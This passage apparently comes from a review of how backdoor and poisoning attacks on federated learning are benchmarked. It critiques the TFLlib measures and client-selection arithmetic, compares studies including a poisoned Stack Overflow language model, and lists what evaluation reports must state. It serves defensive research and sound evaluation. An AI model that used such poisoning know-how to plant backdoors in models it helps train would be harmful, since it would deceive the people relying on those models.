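For backdoors, TFLlib reports the average attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds (BSA) and the standard deviation over the same rounds (BSV, although the V stands for variance). The published formula for BSA sums one round too many. With 500 rounds, it adds 51 rates and divides by 50, so a backdoor that always works would score 102%. A third measure, ACCV, describes how much accuracy on clean inputs varies over the same rounds. BSV only describes variation within one run, so it can't replace repeating the run with other seeds. For untargeted attacks, TFLlib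 averages the accuracy lost compared with normal training.

In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the data sets. The practical results were much less uniform:

- On hospital records, only a backdoor that used rare inputs as its trigger stayed effective. Three other attacks had much lower success rates.
- On shopping records, a split trigger worked well at one share of malicious clients, but accuracy on clean inputs collapsed at the same point, so an operator would probably have noticed.
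- On CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the practical conditions, but variation between runs could also explain it.

They name random client selection as one reason attacks weaken. But as defined, the two settings differ only in heterogeneity, so the comparison may not measure the effect of random selection at all. The heterogeneity in the class mix is also fairly mild. Their Dirichlet parameter is 0.9, while Khan and colleagues used values from 0.5 down to 0.1, and lower values mean more uneven data.

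Model replacement, one of the attacks, normally works by enlarging the malicious update until it dominates the average. Chen and colleagues exclude this enlargement from their practical conditions, which would remove most of the attack's power. They also don't report the triggers, the target classes or the share of poisoned data at each malicious client, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments exactly. TFLlib includes untargeted attacks, but the published results cover only backdoors.

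### How often attackers get picked

To show how unrealistic some assumptions are, Chen and colleagues calculate how many clients an attacker would need in order to have at least four among the ten picked in a round, with 99% probability. Their answer is 71 of the 100 clients. This figure fits a calculation that treats each pick as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. Since it picks ten different clients, 69 are enough:

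$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{3} \binom{69}{j}\binom{31}{10-j}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 99.1\%$$

The correction barely matters, because hardly any attacker could control 69% of the clients. An attack that needs four clients in every round is therefore unrealistic in this system.

But an attack may work with fewer than four malicious clients in a round. With ten malicious clients out of 100, the server picks at least one of them in 67% of rounds and at least four in 0.8%. Over the 2,000 rounds that Chen and colleagues use for images, about 1,340 would include at least one malicious client and about 16 would include four or more.

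The 1-in-100,000 chance of being picked five times in a row, mentioned earlier, is also for one particular client. The chance that at least one of ten malicious clients takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%. Random selection makes attacks weaker and less regular, but it does not stop an attacker who can wait to be selected.

### Why both findings can be true

Khan and colleagues found that common tests make defences look too good, and Chen and colleagues found that common tests make attacks look too dangerous. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of papers, and researchers have little to gain from making the tests of their own methods harder. A new defence looks better against a weak attack on easy data, while a new attack looks better when the attacker controls many clients, takes part in every round and knows what the honest clients send.

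Six of the eight well-known forms of update poisoning that Zhang and colleagues describe rely on information from other clients. Chen and colleagues consider access to honest clients' updates unrealistic, so malicious clients in TFLlib can use only one another's updates. Dao and colleagues found programming errors in published attack code that inflated reported success rates.

The two studies tested largely different conditions. The loss of up to 50% came from an untargeted attack by 20% of clients on a system with a robust rule. The TFLlib results are for backdoors planted by at most 10% of clients in a system with no defence.

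Khan and colleagues found both effects with the same attack. They trained a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with about 300,000 users as clients and 50 picked per round. The attack did serious damage to plain averaging when 20% of clients were malicious, but an attacker would need to control about 60,000 devices to reach that share. Below a few per cent (they give the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another), the attack had no effect, even though plain averaging has no defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured some damage to plain averaging on other data with only 0.01% of clients malicious, so no single percentage is safe for every system.

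Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients picked per round had no noticeable effect on attacks, except for update poisoning against plain averaging. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of adding a second attacker in vertical federated learning depended on its target class: two attackers with the same target class did much better than one, while two with different target classes interfered with each other.

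A useful test sets realistic limits on the attacker first and then looks for the strongest attack within them. When the clients are a few companies, one malicious client may be a large share of the total and may take part in every round. When they are millions of phones, the test should make only a small share malicious and select participants at random. In both cases the attacker should know which defence is in use and adapt to it, because real attackers may find out.

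### Seeds and settings

A well-chosen test can still mislead if it is run too few times. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of backdoors in intrusion detectors, first used three seeds and then six. For one defence, the average attack success rate rose from 36% to 48%. If the first three runs are among the six, the three new ones must have averaged 60%. On another data set, a defence had a large and significant advantage with three seeds that disappeared with six.

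Six seeds is also the minimum for a win on every seed to pass the usual 5% threshold in the sign-based test described earlier, since $2/2^6 = 0.031$.

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, three different untargeted attacks on Krum gave exactly the same average error over five seeds, 23.81 ± 10.01. Krum probably kept the same honest updates under all three attacks. If so, the wide spread comes from the seeds and Krum's choices among honest clients, not from the attacks. The study had only four clients, which also made its trimmed-mean and median defences identical. If the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest of four values, it averages the middle two, which is the median.

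A score can also depend on how a study defines its measure, even when the measure is plain accuracy. Muallem and colleagues report that, without an attack, their intrusion detector's accuracy is 99.92% when each client tests on its own data and 99.96% on a shared test set. This gap of 0.04 percentage points is twice the largest change that label flipping caused.

The way researchers choose a defence's settings can also bias a comparison. If they try several settings against the attack and report only the best, they have in effect tuned the defence to the test. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026) avoided this for a defence that adds random noise by fixing the noise level before running any attack. The first three levels considered lowered accuracy by 2.1, 4.7 and 16.1 points without an attack. The study then tried lower levels and chose one that lowered accuracy by 0.8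 points. The paper also reports correcting how its defences handled part of the model and replacing the affected results with 60 new runs.

### What a report must state

Two scores are comparable only if a reader can check that they come from similar tests. A report should therefore state:

- **The system:** the data set and model, the number of clients, how many take part in each round and how the server picks them, how the data are divided (with the parameter), the training method, the number of rounds, and the aggregation rule with its settings.
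- **The attack:** the number of malicious clients, whether the server picks them like all others, how much of their data they poison, when they start and stop, what they know about the defence and the other clients, and the trigger and target class if there are any.
- **The measures:** the formula for each one, which examples and rounds it covers, and whether a loss is in percentage points or relative to the starting value.
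- **The runs:** the number of seeds, the result for each seed, what the figure after a ± sign means, how many runs failed, and how the researchers chose the settings.
- **The comparisons:** results with and without the attack and the defence, the background rate for a backdoor, and every attack tried, including any designed against this defence.
- **The certificate, if there is one:** the number of malicious clients it covers, its assumptions, its confidence level and how much it varies with the grouping.

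The description of the hypothetical traffic classifier includes the test set, the aggregation rule and the confusion matrices, but leaves out how many companies took part, how many were malicious and how many break-ins those companies relabelled. Label flipping lowered the share of break-ins detected from 88% to 16%. If another detector's share fell only to 60%, readers couldn't tell without these numbers whether it was more robust or had faced a weaker attack.
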